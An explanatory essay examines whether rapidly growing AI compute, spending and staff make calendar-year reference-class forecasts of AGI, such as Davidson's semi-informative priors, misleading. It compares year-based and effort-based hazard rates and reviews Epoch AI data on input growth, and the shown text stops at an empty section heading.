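# Whether Rapidly Growing AI Investment Removes AGI from the Class of Fixed-Effort Programs

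## What does it mean to forecast AGI from earlier programs?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive. One way to estimate the date is to look up how long earlier attempts at ambitious technologies took and treat AGI as another such attempt, ignoring nearly everything about how AI works. Critics reply that those older programs had roughly steady money and staff, while the computing power and spending behind AI multiply every year. If they are right, a year of AI research now achieves far more than a year of the older programs did, so the number of years is the wrong basis for a forecast.

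The definition of AGI above follows Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It covers both a single system that can do all the tasks and a collection of narrower systems that can do them all together. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, with no condition on price. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND, defines it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

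The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The same survey's median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. Some people use the term "AGI" without defining it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither named a definition or a test.

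### Reference classes, base rates and hazard rates

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls how he and a team set out in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, each member privately estimated how long the team would take to submit a finished draft, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team a little below average. The team took eight more years to finish the book, which was never used.

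Fox's other teams were a *reference class*, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to forecast a new one. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class; here, 60% of the teams finished. Kahneman calls a forecast based on the class the outside view, and one based on the team's own plans and progress the inside view. The forecaster starts from the outside view, then adjusts for what is special about the case. Kahneman warns against making much of how closely the outside view matched the outcome here, which he writes was a fluke. His case for the method is that a properly chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies.

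The forecast depends heavily on which reference class counts as "properly chosen." Kahneman's team was a curriculum team, but it was also a committee, a government contractor and a group of first-time textbook authors, and each of those classes has its own base rate.

A base rate of 60% does not show when a team will succeed. To estimate timing, forecasters use a *hazard rate*, the chance that a team reaches its goal in the next period, given that it has not reached it yet. If there were ten teams like Fox's, and two finished in the eighth year, two in the ninth, two in the tenth and four never, the hazard rate would be zero for the first seven years. It would be 20% in the eighth year (two of ten teams), 25% in the ninth (two of the remaining eight) and 33% in the tenth (two of the remaining six), then zero again. A forecast therefore has to account for failure so far, because a team that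 has worked for eleven years without finishing its book has quite different prospects from a team in its eighth year, even though both belong to the same class.

From such a record, a forecaster can calculate a *calendar-time base rate*, the share of comparable programs that succeed per year of trying. People have used this kind of number to forecast AGI.

### The class of ambitious technologies

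Davidson considered four reference classes and judged the most informative to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is explicitly trying to build. In a supplement to his report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, "feasible" means that a large proportion of experts believe the technology will be possible eventually, and a reasonable proportion believe it may be possible within a number of decades. AGI meets both conditions. It has also been an explicit goal of the field since the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop, which people usually take as the start of AI research.

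Davidson lists 11 successful examples, with a median completion time of 75 years, but the times vary widely. Physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930, and they had built an atom bomb 15 years later, in 1945. Medicine took 62 years to go from folk remedies for infection in 1900 to most of today's classes of antibiotics by 1962. Solar power took 136 years, from the first panel in 1881 to 2017, to reach 2.6% of the world's electricity, and the steam engine took 148 years, from 1712 to 1860, to supply 80% of power in the United States.

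The start and end dates for nearly all of these examples are judgment calls. Davidson counts the 1969 Moon landing as taking some 70 years because he starts around 1900, before controlled flight, but it took only eight years from President Kennedy's commitment in 1961. The words "explicitly trying" also fit some of the examples rather loosely. The chemists of 1789 were not working towards a periodic table, and the people who sold the first steam engines were not planning to power most of America. Davidson partly grants this point. He writes that goals a field sets in advance may succeed less often than open-ended exploration, which would be a reason to expect less of AGI than of the other examples.

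The bigger problem is that Davidson chose every example because it had succeeded. He acknowledges leaving out many failed research efforts, any of which AGI might resemble more closely. He offers two partial replies. Research communities do not usually sustain an effort for decades on something infeasible, so the survival of AI research is some evidence that AGI is feasible. Experts also think it is. The first reply looks weak given fusion power, which physicists have pursued since the 1950s without yet running a commercial plant. Davidson does not rely on it much either. He cuts his cautious estimate of the yearly chance by a factor of three to account for the bias towards successes.

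### What the class implies in years

To make a forecast from the class, Davidson treats each calendar year of sustained AI research as a *trial*, a unit of time or input that might have produced AGI and that counts as a failure if it did not. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that dividing successes by trials is useless here because it gives a probability of zero for any technology that does not exist yet.

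A standard fix is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(*n* + 2). Applied to AGI, the rule gives the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten, which is implausibly high for an ambitious research project. Even after 64 years of failure, it still gives an optimistic 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036.

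Davidson keeps the machinery and replaces the opening 50% with a *first-trial probability* that he takes from reference classes. This is the chance of success assigned to the first trial, before any failures are seen. If it is 1/*N*, then in his preferred version of the model the chance for the next year, after *n* failures, is

1/(*N* + *n*).

It follows that a first-trial probability of 1/*N* gives exactly a 50% chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years, so a median of 75 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76. Before any correction, Davidson takes his list to suggest a range of 1/100 to 1/50. He lowers this to 1/300 to account for failures missing from the list and because AGI may be harder than anything on it.

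By the end of 2020, the field had gone 64 years without achieving AGI, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/364, or a little under 0.3%. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving 363/379, or about 96%. The chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, was therefore about 4%.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI within 100 years of effort | Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 |
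|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.52% |

Almost all the disagreement this method allows is about the first-trial probability, in the left-hand column. Moving the start from 1956 to 1945, the year of the first general-purpose digital computer, lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 4.1%, and moving it to 2000 raises the estimate to 4.8%. Davidson calls the arguments for his first-trial probability fairly weak, and he thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. His other classes do not narrow this range much. Notable mathematical conjectures, for instance, suggest a figure near 1/170, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

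The 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from the first part of it. In this model, a very low forecast must come from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take many centuries.

If the same formula is extended to count 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027 to 2036 is 10/379, or about 2.6%. The calculation treats those six years only as years without AGI, regardless of what AI systems learned to do in them. Davidson lists this among the weaknesses of his framework, which leaves out evidence about how close AGI is and how fast researchers are approaching it. Forecasts that use such evidence differ greatly from this one. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from prediction markets and from models built on computing trends are now in the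 2030s. Davidson's own overall estimate for 2036 was 8%, twice the figure he got by counting calendar years, mostly because he also ran the model with trials that measure research labor and computation.

### Yearly effort and cumulative effort

A calendar year counts as a trial only if a serious field is making a sustained effort, but the size of that effort doesn't affect the count. A year in which the field employs five hundred people counts the same as one in which it employs fifty thousand.

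*Yearly effort* is the input of one year, whether in money, researcher-years or computation, while *cumulative effort* is all the input spent on the goal to date. Suppose two laboratories are both ten years old and have 100 researchers today, so their yearly effort is the same. The first has always had 100 researchers and has put in 1,000 researcher-years. The second has doubled its staff every year and has put in only about 200, half of them in the past year. Next year the first will add another 100 researcher-years, or 10% of its total, while the second will add 200, doubling its total. A forecast that counts calendar years as trials would still count one trial for each laboratory that year.

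The steady laboratory is a *fixed-effort program*, meaning that its yearly input stays roughly constant and its cumulative effort grows in a straight line. Its progress can be measured in years or in inputs with little difference, since each year adds about the same amount of input. The choice matters much more for the doubling laboratory, where a forecaster might prefer an *effort-based rate*, the chance of success per unit of input instead of per year. The objection to Davidson's calendar figure is that the earlier programs resembled the steady laboratory, while AI resembles the doubling one.

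### Crash programs and stalled programs

Discussions of "earlier programs" tend to conflate two kinds of program whose durations mean different things. Apollo was a crash program. A president set the deadline, Congress paid to meet it, and the eight years it took reflect that political choice as well as the difficulty of the task. Fusion power is a long program that stalls. Nobody could enforce a deadline for it, and because it is unfinished, the years spent so far give only a lower bound on how long it takes.

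Lists of ambitious technologies can easily group such cases together. *Overview*, an undated working document on how research fields develop, includes fusion reactors, RNA vaccines and AI up to its first "winter", the funding slump of the 1970s, among its ten technologies. This grouping does no harm in a study of how young fields become self-sustaining, which is the document's purpose, but it matters more when forecasting a completion date. A median of completion times has to exclude fusion, which has not been completed, and this exclusion is another form of Davidson's bias towards successes. A hazard rate can include fusion as some 70 failed trials, one for each year. But pooling those with Apollo's eight years gives one success in nearly 80 program-years, or a little over 1% a year, which is far too low for a funded race to the Moon and, on the record so far, too high for fusion.

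Calling a program a "crash program" or a "stalled program" doesn't establish whether it was fixed-effort. A crash program's budget can rise sharply and collapse within a decade. A stalled program may have had level funding, or it may have stalled because its funding fell. Do AI's fast-growing inputs rule out comparing it with programs like these? If years are the wrong unit, does counting inputs instead fix the comparison?

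## Why would growing inputs make years a misleading measure?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy on AI, argued for counting inputs instead of years in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He started with *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train one AI model. It had risen by more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since 1952, and perhaps by 24. A little more than half of that rise took the 58 years to 2010, and the rest took 13 years, so developers were adding orders of magnitude about four times as fast as before. If AGI needs some unknown amount of computation, and each order of magnitude is about as likely as the next to be enough, then a year in which developers add four times as many orders of magnitude has roughly four times the chance of producing AGI.

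Shulman's data came from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers were spending similar amounts on each experiment and getting more compute for their money. After 2010, training compute doubled about every six months. The trend rises from about 3 × 10⁴ calculations in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010 and 8 × 10²³ for the largest systems in 2022. This rise of a little over 19 orders of magnitude is smaller than Shulman's total, but about half of it did come before 2010.

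To turn this into a probability, Shulman estimated a range for how much computation AGI would take. He told Patel that it would probably take more than a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute, and that he would be very surprised if it took more than rerunning evolution by brute force. In the 2000s he would have spread his belief fairly evenly across that range, over amounts such as 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ calculations. He expected the current scale-up to cover about half of what remained of the range in the next ten years or so. He therefore gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving during the scale-up, assuming anyone ever builds it.

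Shulman's "half" depends on the growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute grew by 0.6 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for most systems after 2010. At that rate, ten years would cover six or seven orders, half of a range of 12 to 14. But for the largest models, from late 2015 on, compute grew by only about 0.4 orders a year, so ten years would cover four orders, or about 30% of the range. The slower figure comes from just 16 systems, and the researchers thought the slowdown might be noise.

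Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the same reasoning persuaded him in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He used to think that anyone who put so much probability on this decade was making the classic mistake of believing their own time is special. He changed his mind when he decided that people should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude AGI needs, rather than how many years. Moore's law in its heyday delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, while he expected more than ten in the 2020s. His count is higher than Shulman's partly because he measures "effective compute", which counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as extra computation.

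### From doublings to a chance per year

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt had already worked out the general case in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project. His examples include an economical fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture and machine superintelligence. Each problem has a difficulty *D*. People solve it once they have spent *D* resources on it, and get nothing before then. Nobody knows *D*, and as a rough test of real ignorance, he suggests that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

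For problems like this he proposes a *log-uniform prior*, an initial belief that gives equal probability to each doubling of the effort that might be needed. Suppose a field's cumulative effort has reached *z* without success, and the goal could need at most *y*. The failures so far have ruled out everything below *z*. If the field adds effort *a* in the coming year, its chance of success in that year is

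log((*z* + *a*)/*z*) / log(*y*/*z*),

which is the number of doublings crossed during the year divided by the number of doublings left. The lower end of the range has dropped out of the formula. Once a field has passed the fruit fly, it makes no difference whether the range began with a fruit fly or an ant.

A program with constant effort adds a tenth to its cumulative effort in its 11th year, or 0.14 doublings, but only a seventieth in its 71st year, or 0.02 doublings. The number of doublings left hardly changes over that time, so the hazard rate is roughly proportional to one over the years elapsed. Davidson's calendar formula, 1/(*N* + *n*), behaves the same way once the number of failed years *n* is much larger than *N*.

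Now suppose that effort triples every year. Cumulative effort soon triples every year too, because the latest year's effort exceeds that of all earlier years combined. It then goes through log₂ 3, or about 1.58, doublings a year, in the 71st year as in the 11th. Each extra unit of effort is worth less as the total grows, but the field adds enough extra units to cancel this out. The hazard rate rises rather than falls, because fewer doublings are left each year.

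If 20 doublings remain, the steady program has a chance of 0.02/20 in its 71st year, or about 0.1%. The tripling program has a chance of 1.58/20, or 7.9%. Over ten years, the chances are about 1% and 79%. The steady program would need more than 70 million years to complete all 20 doublings, and the tripling program would need less than 13 years.

| Doublings left | Growth in cumulative effort needed to cover them | Chance next year, steady effort for 70 years | Chance next year, effort tripling yearly | Years to cover the range while tripling |
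|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 0.2% | 16% | 6 |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 0.1% | 7.9% | 13 |
| 60 | 1 billion billion-fold | 0.03% | 2.6% | 38 |

The chances in the tripling column are about 77 times those in the steady column, however many doublings are left. But multiplying a historical base rate by 77 would be a mistake. On Davidson's uncorrected figures for successful technologies, a program still trying in its 71st year has a chance of about 0.6% to 0.8%, several times the steady program's chance in any row of the table. A program with constant effort would have that chance only if it were about three doublings from the end of its range. It is more likely that inputs were growing in many of the fields behind Davidson's figures, in which case the base rate would already include some of the effect of growth.

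Measured by training compute, AI was not a steady program before 2010 either. Its training compute doubled about 0.56 times a year then and about 2.1 times a year afterwards. Shulman's factor is four rather than 77 because he was comparing AI with its own past.

A recent surge in effort also takes time to raise the cumulative total much. If a program has had constant effort for 70 years and now starts tripling it every year, the first year adds three units (years of the original effort) to the existing 70, or 0.06 doublings. The program doesn't reach 1.4 doublings in a single year until the sixth year.

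### Where the reasoning could fail

The calculation holds only if AGI is feasible, the range has an upper end, each doubling is equally likely to be the one that suffices, and the input being counted is the one that matters.

The easiest issue to handle is whether AGI is feasible. Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that the goal is possible. In the comments on the Global Priorities Project post, he said that forecasters who don't assume this should multiply the result by the probability that the goal is possible. That probability falls as effort accumulates without success. Someone who starts out 80% sure that AGI is feasible should be only 67% sure after the field crosses half the range without achieving it. Davidson found that an initial 20% weight on AGI being impossible lowered his log-uniform forecast for 2036 from 28% to 22%, which is still well above the calendar forecast of 4%.

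The upper end matters more. Davidson's range starts at 10²¹ calculations, roughly enough to run a human brain for two weeks, and ends at 10⁴¹, a colleague's estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. The range spans 20 orders of magnitude, so each gets 5% of the probability, or 4% after he sets aside a fifth in case AGI needs more computation than evolution did. By 2020 developers had crossed about 2.7 of the 20 orders. If computation became 100 times cheaper by 2036 and the largest training run then cost $100 million, they would cross about 3.3 more, and the chance of AGI by that date would be 15%, or 29% if the run cost $100 billion. At the end of 2020, about 57 doublings remained in this range, which puts AI close to the bottom row of the table.

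A fixed upper end also changes what a forecaster learns from failure. If the answer must lie within the range, ruling out one part makes the rest more likely, so each doubling that fails to produce AGI raises the chance that the next one will succeed. Without an upper end, each failure lowers that chance because it suggests that the problem is harder than it looked. Shulman's 24 orders of magnitude are about 80 doublings. If each doubling counts as a trial, Laplace's rule, which has no upper end, gives the next doubling a 1/82 chance of success, or 1.2%, after 80 failures. The log-uniform prior with 20 doublings left gives it 5%, about four times as much, even though both forecasters agree that AI is crossing doublings quickly.

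Evolution produced general intelligence, so the process is known to work, but 10⁴¹ may be too low as an upper end. The figure counts only the computation inside nervous systems, and an AI developer who tried to repeat evolution would also have to simulate an environment for the animals. Davidson ran another version of his model in which AGI has only a 50% chance of having arrived by that point. The forecasts for 2036 fell from 15% to 13% with the cheaper run and from 29% to 22% with the more expensive one, so they don't depend on the upper end being a hard limit.

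A forecaster can also do without an upper end. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, in a working paper announced by the research institute MIRI, argued for a Pareto distribution over the time until researchers can see how far away AGI is. Cotton-Barratt applies the same distribution to resources. After *z* units of failed effort, the chance of success from one more unit is α/*z*, where the forecaster has to choose α. If effort grows exponentially, the yearly chance of success stays constant. Its size depends on α, which Cotton-Barratt admits is hard to settle in advance. If α is 1, which amounts to Laplace's rule in continuous form, every doubling of effort has a 50% chance of success. That rate can't be right for training compute, which has doubled more than 60 times without producing AGI.

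#### Does every doubling count equally?

Cotton-Barratt treats doublings alike because someone who doesn't know the scale of a problem has no grounds for favoring one scale over another. He calls the result a crude approximation and describes cases where it fails. If a slow but certain method exists, probability should concentrate around the effort that method requires, because the problem will take that much effort unless someone finds a shortcut. Rerunning evolution looks like such a method for AGI. A forecaster who takes it seriously should move some probability from the nearer doublings to the far end of the range, which Shulman's flat spread doesn't do.

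People can also often see that success is not close. Cotton-Barratt points out that we don't need to know how hard fusion is to be sure that spending another $100 won't achieve it today. Shulman made a similar correction. He told Patel that in 2005 he would have lowered his estimate for AGI in the next five or ten years because nothing then suggested it was close. By 2023, he thought the rapid progress of language models was a reason to raise it.

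In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt gave a reason, beyond a forecaster's ignorance, to expect equal returns per doubling across a whole research field. Suppose a field contains many problems, with difficulties spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and benefits unrelated to difficulty. If researchers solve the easiest first, each order of magnitude holds about as many problems as the last and yields about as much benefit, but takes ten times as much work. He expects this pattern to break down near the beginning and end of a field. It also fails when one discovery matters far more than the rest, and in that case he recommends the model for a single problem. AGI may well be such a discovery, so the argument better supports steady progress toward AGI than an equal chance of reaching it in each doubling.

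Another possible assumption is that equal *amounts* of effort have an equal chance of success, as when a laboratory tests a fixed library of compounds and knows that one of them works. With 20 doublings left, nearly all the effort is still to come, so the chance of success next year is about 1 in 73 million for the steady program and about 1 in 520,000 for the tripling program. The tripling program would be certain to finish within 13 years, but with a two-thirds chance of finishing in the final twelve months. Growth helps more under this assumption than under the log-uniform one, but it gives no reason to expect success soon.

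Davidson rejects assigning equal probability to equal amounts of effort because it doesn't reflect deep uncertainty about the order of magnitude of effort that AGI needs. He seems right, because someone who spreads belief evenly over amounts is 90% confident that the answer lies in the top order of magnitude of the range, which is inconsistent with being deeply uncertain.

#### Doublings of what?

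Ignorance of scale doesn't by itself favor inputs over years. A forecaster with no idea how long AGI will take could spread belief evenly over doublings of *time*. After 70 years, the next year would be only 0.02 doublings, whatever the budget. This forecaster claims no more knowledge than Shulman does, but would give a far lower chance of AGI next year.

Shulman thinks the arrival of AGI depends on how much input has gone in, while the other forecaster thinks it depends on how much time has passed. Shulman told Patel that the second view doesn't hold up very well, citing solar power and the Human Genome Project as cases where more investment brought faster progress. Critics can accept that inputs matter but argue that computation is the wrong one to count, because something scarcer limits progress.

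The estimated chance of AGI depends heavily on which input is measured. Davidson estimated growth in researchers from the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which grew by about 11% a year over two decades in his preferred source. At that rate, total researcher-years grow by about 0.15 doublings a year. If 20 doublings of the chosen input were left, the chance of AGI in the next year would be about 0.75% using researcher-years and more than 10% using training compute at its 2010s growth rate.

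Sevilla and colleagues recorded the training compute of individual systems, which is also not a measure of cumulative effort. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research to date, but he used the largest training run because it is easier to measure and forecast. This substitution works while the largest run grows quickly and takes a stable share of the total. If the largest run triples every year, so does the sum of all runs so far.

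The two measures give different results when training runs stop growing. Suppose developers repeat a training run of the same size every year for ten years, trying a new idea each time. Their cumulative effort keeps rising, so a forecaster who counts it gives them some chance of success each year. Under Davidson's definition, there are no trials in those years, because no run is larger than the one before. That would be reasonable if AGI only required a big enough model, as comparisons with brains and evolution suggest, but wrong if AGI required an idea that researchers could find by experimenting with runs of the same size.

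## How fast are the inputs to AI growing?

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but no other major input to AI has clearly kept up. Investment by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, and the number of AI researchers has probably grown even more slowly. The claim that AI's inputs multiply every year therefore needs to be checked separately for each input.

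In 2024 Jaime Sevilla, director of the research institute Epoch AI and first author of the training-compute study that Shulman used, said he could not name another economic input growing as fast as training compute. The comparison slightly favors AI, because the resources used to train a single model can grow faster than the industry's total if that model takes a larger share. Economists usually measure inputs such as steel or electricity as totals for a whole economy. The closest equivalents for AI are world output of AI chips and spending on data centers, and both grow more slowly than training compute.

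### Growth rates, input by input

Most of the current figures come from Epoch AI, which keeps public databases of AI models, chips and companies. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable ones at any given time, is growing about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is about twice the pace that Sevilla and colleagues found for the largest models up to 2022, although Epoch AI's estimate covers only language models. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

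The evidence for this trend is weakest for the most recent period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models have been limited since early 2025, so a slowdown since then could have gone unnoticed.

Spending on compute is better documented. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reports that it has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has also disclosed that its data centers could draw 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses these disclosures to estimate that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, or about fourfold a year.

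Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when buying surged after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

The slowest-growing of the money figures is the capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five cloud companies that build most of the data centers. These companies report capex to investors under different definitions, so Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* calculates a consistent measure from their financial filings. By that measure, capex has grown about 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. According to Epoch AI's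 *The Epoch Brief* (2026), spending reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 11% more than in the previous quarter. That pace would compound to about 52% a year, but one quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown, and the total was within 1% of Epoch's February projection.

People are much harder to count than chips. Headcounts in Epoch AI's company database imply that Anthropic's staff has been growing about threefold a year and OpenAI's about 1.7-fold. The OpenAI figure is uncertain because market-research firms have lately put the company's headcount at about twice what press reports suggest. Headcounts also include salespeople and lawyers, and a researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic adds to Anthropic's research staff without enlarging the field.

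No field-wide count of researchers for 2025 or 2026 is as good as the chip data. Davidson used the number of papers as a proxy, but those counts end before ChatGPT and the hiring boom that followed. Extending them to the present might not help much, since researchers now use AI to help write papers. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. If the same is happening in AI research, the number of papers could rise quickly without any more people writing them.

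| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 6 months | 2023 to 2026 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 4× | 6 months | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 8 months | recent years | Epoch AI |
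| Anthropic's staff | 3× | 8 months | recent years | Epoch AI's company database |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× (about 6× in 2023) | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Capex of the five largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 16 months | since March 2023 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's staff | 1.7× | 16 months | recent years | Epoch AI's company database |
| AI papers, as a proxy for researchers | 1.1× | 6 to 7 years | two decades to about 2020 | Davidson |

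### Why the rates differ

Computing power grows faster than capex partly because chips keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending grows 1.7-fold and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation, the computation bought grows about 2.2-fold, which accounts for most of the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power it shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

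The leading labs have also been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. In 2025 the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled while OpenAI's quadrupled, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. This source of growth is limited, since a lab's share can't exceed 100%.

The limit was still some way off at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates of the compute used by five leading developers at that time (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but data centers take time to install them, and Epoch's rough guess is that 12 to 16 million were running. On these estimates, the five labs used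 between 38% and 51% of the world's working AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running openly available models, and uses such as image generation, biology, robotics and choosing which ads and posts people see.

These shares are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which together own about a third of the world's AI compute but do not give all of it to their AI labs. Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

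Rising prices can also make spending grow faster than computing power. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, as Anthropic and OpenAI competed for a tight supply. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion. About $5 billion of that went to short-term contracts, which cost considerably more than multi-year ones. If the short-term compute cost 50% more, everything Anthropic bought would have cost about $8.2 billion at multi-year prices. So some of the fourfold growth in Anthropic's spending reflects higher prices, and a forecaster who measures effort in dollars will slightly overestimate the growth in Anthropic's computing.

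### Investment and research effort

AI investment includes much that isn't research. It pays for chips, buildings and power equipment that companies will use for years, for whatever purpose earns money. Research effort is the labor and computation that go into developing better models, and only this effort matches what a base rate for ambitious technologies is meant to measure.

Much of the labs' own compute goes to *inference*, the running of finished models for customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving a larger share to research in 2024, so its research compute grew more slowly than its total. For example, if research's share fell from two-thirds to half while total compute quadrupled, research compute would only have tripled.

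Customers may well keep pushing down the share of computing power that goes to research. In an analysis that Epoch AI summarizes, Luke Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the capacity of the world's chips to serve tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) is growing three- to fourfold a year. Demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year. A lab short of chips has to choose between serving paying customers and running experiments.

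Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models, and it reports the same pattern at other labs. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took more than half of OpenAI's total compute in 2024, even counting the compute used to serve customers.

These shares give a rough estimate that the final training runs forecasters track used less than 10% of the world's AI compute. If the five labs had 38% of the total and all split it as OpenAI did in 2025, about 19% of the world's AI compute went to their research, and final training runs were a minority of that. The other labs may divide their compute quite differently, but even a large error would leave most AI investment outside these training runs.

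Training compute can serve as a proxy for research effort only while final training runs take a steady share of research compute. If a lab cut back on experiments to train a much larger model, its training compute would jump while its total research effort stayed the same.

#### What Anthropic's money buys

Anthropic's accounts show how much of an AI company's spending goes to research. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* divides its 2025 costs of about $9.7 billion into three parts:

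- $4.1 billion, or 42%, for research compute
- $2.7 billion, or 28%, for serving customers
- $2.9 billion, or 30%, for staff and everything else

Epoch based these figures on press reports about the company's own projections late in the year, and calls them somewhat speculative. It estimated the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of the $4.5 billion in revenue as costs. It assumed that all of those costs were for compute.

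Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish more detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent 45% of its costs in the first nine months of 2025 on research compute, 12% on serving customers and 15% on staff. For Z.ai, the figures were 59%, 3% and 23% in the first half of 2025. Both companies had tiny revenues, so they had little serving to pay for. Research compute was the largest item at all three companies, and it was about two and a half to three times staff costs at the two where Epoch could separate staff costs.

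Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third, far more than it spent in all of 2025. Compute and infrastructure made up $9.9 billion of the third-quarter total, more than the $8.9 billion that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives for the whole first half of the year.

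The jump in Anthropic's total expenses is not a good measure of growth in its research. The third-quarter costs include $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' charitable donations. Revenue was also about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so the company had many more customers to serve. The $895 billion it has promised to spend in future, mostly on compute and infrastructure, is an even worse measure of research done so far.

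Staff numbers have not kept pace with any of this. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put yearly revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, both higher than at any technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. Revenue per employee was still rising quickly, so headcount was growing more slowly than revenue.

### Do AI agents count as researchers?

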